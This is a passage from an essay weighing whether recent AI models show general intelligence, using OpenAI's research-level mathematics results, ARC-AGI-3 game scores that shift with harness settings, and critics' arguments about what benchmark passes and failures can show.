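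Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognised the object in the original now gets it badly wrong. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood the picture. Later experiments suggested that these programs respond consistently to real features of pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which don't lead us to doubt that people are intelligent. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one high score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

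That seems right about a single failure, but not about many. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments one is interested in. So someone interested in ordinary human life can count widespread failures there against a machine, however well it does elsewhere.

### Mathematics that no person had done

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI with definite answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that open research problems usually demand more, because they require a complete argument in a specialised field, and experts must judge whether it is right.

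Astra has also produced work of this kind. A version still in development found the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company says each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

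On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published much more, this time 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If each group deals with one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems.

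Checking all the manuscripts will take a long time. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that haven't been checked this way.

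Writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job. In one example from Epoch AI, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code. Even then, a mathematician has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended problem and decide whether the result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

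If each group has one main result, 42 per cent comes to about 156 results. Even if all the others were wrong, these would be a remarkable specialist success. They are less useful for judging generality, because outsiders can't try the unreleased model on anything else. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That list would help show whether the model solves most problems up to a certain difficulty, like system A, or does well only in certain branches of mathematics.

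### The same models in unfamiliar games

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had especially uneven abilities. OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. Yet Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games without instructions.

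OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. A person with only that record would have to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

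OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised long records instead of losing the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same scale. If both figures are right, the settings explain much, but not all, of Sol's poor result.

Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model keeps, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

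| System | Test | Result | What it measures | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | correct answers | OpenAI |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | about 4,000 mathematical problems | 372 groups of results | problems solved or advanced | The Indian Express, from OpenAI's figures |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | few actions compared with people | OpenAI |
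| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 public games, OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | few actions compared with people | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | few actions compared with people | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | few actions compared with people | ARC Prize |

The percentages for mathematics and for games measure different things. Even a player who finishes a game level loses marks for taking too many moves, so Astra's 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that it failed 37 per cent of the games.

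Memory seems to matter more in these games than how long the model thinks. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort and the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, it did worse at low effort (17.5 per cent) than at none (35.2 per cent), possibly because at low effort it worked things out in private and didn't write them down.

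ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human testers didn't forget their plans after every move. The lower score does show that Astra wasn't good enough at deciding what it would need to remember. But with a working memory it could learn the games, and it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

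By September 2026, this test of supposedly easy tasks no longer showed the gap it had shown a few months earlier. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

OSWorld 2.0 tests everyday computer use, which is closer to ordinary work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra is "state-of-the-art" at using computer programs by itself. "State-of-the-art" here means better than other machines, so an ordinary office worker might still do better than Astra.

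### Does an open problem need more breadth than chess?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply to Chen and colleagues that doing well on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Their argument has three parts:

1. A benchmark tests a limited skill under controlled conditions, so a good score tells us little about how a system copes when conditions change.
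2. Developers can train a system on the test itself or on very similar material.
3. Two systems can give the same answers for quite different reasons, and these reasons affect what each does in a new situation.

In one experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. They could sort new photographs too, but nobody concludes from this that they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models still answered confidently.

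Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Erdős problems. They say the models solved them mainly by quickly searching through known techniques and combining them, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The complaint about the missing citations gives this some support. But human mathematicians also do much of their work by combining known techniques, and we don't usually think this shows a lack of general intelligence.

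A defender of the machines can answer that research mathematics needs more breadth than chess. A chess program is given the board, the legal moves and a clear definition of winning. Anyone working on an open problem has to understand a question written for experts, choose from methods in many fields, keep a long argument consistent and notice mistakes in it.

The unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is a good example. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, until an OpenAI model found a family of better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or built to search for proofs. If so, we can't dismiss the result as the work of a specialist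 system like a chess program. The October results support the same conclusion because they span algebra, geometry, logic and computer science.

But a task can need more breadth than chess and still need much less than ordinary life. A model doing research mathematics never has to calm an angry customer or notice that the person it is talking to has misunderstood. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much breadth it needs. People may see research mathematics as a sign of AGI partly because most of us find it so hard, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests.

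Mathematics also suits the way developers train models, because answers are right or wrong and models can learn from their mistakes. It is much harder to mark millions of attempts at comforting a friend. About five years before the October release, an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a test of school arithmetic on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Models may have got far ahead in mathematics since then because they could practise it more easily. If so, their success in it tells us little about their other abilities.

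### What passing and failing can rule out

If a test is fair and we take its result at face value, the definitions of the two bars settle part of the question.

| Result | Shared-ability bar | Best-human bar |
|---|---|---|
| Machine fails a task that nearly everyone can do | not met | not met |
| Machine passes such a task | one requirement met | one requirement met |
| Machine fails a specialist task | no effect | not met |
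| Machine passes a specialist task | no effect | one requirement met |

Solving an open problem is therefore no evidence that a machine can do what nearly everyone can do. Even if the bar is what the best humans can do, the problem is only one of very many tasks the machine would have to manage. Failing to solve it is no evidence against general intelligence in the ordinary sense, since nearly everyone would fail too.

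Failure on ordinary tasks is more serious, but it matters how many tasks the machine fails. Suppose that a generally intelligent system, human or artificial, has a 5 per cent chance of failing each ordinary task, and that its failures are independent. On 20 tasks, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one, so we would expect a single failure, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of failing five or more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are thus right that one odd mistake proves little, but five mistakes in 20 would be good evidence against generality. A tester would first have to rule out causes like the one OpenAI found in July, when the software around the model kept discarding the model's plans.

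Success on ordinary tasks, such as those in GAIA, is weaker evidence. These tasks also don't reveal rare abilities. Ana's neighbours could watch her cook and plan trips for years without learning that she can prove theorems. To find out whether a machine can discover anything new, we have to give it an unsolved problem or something like the Einstein test.
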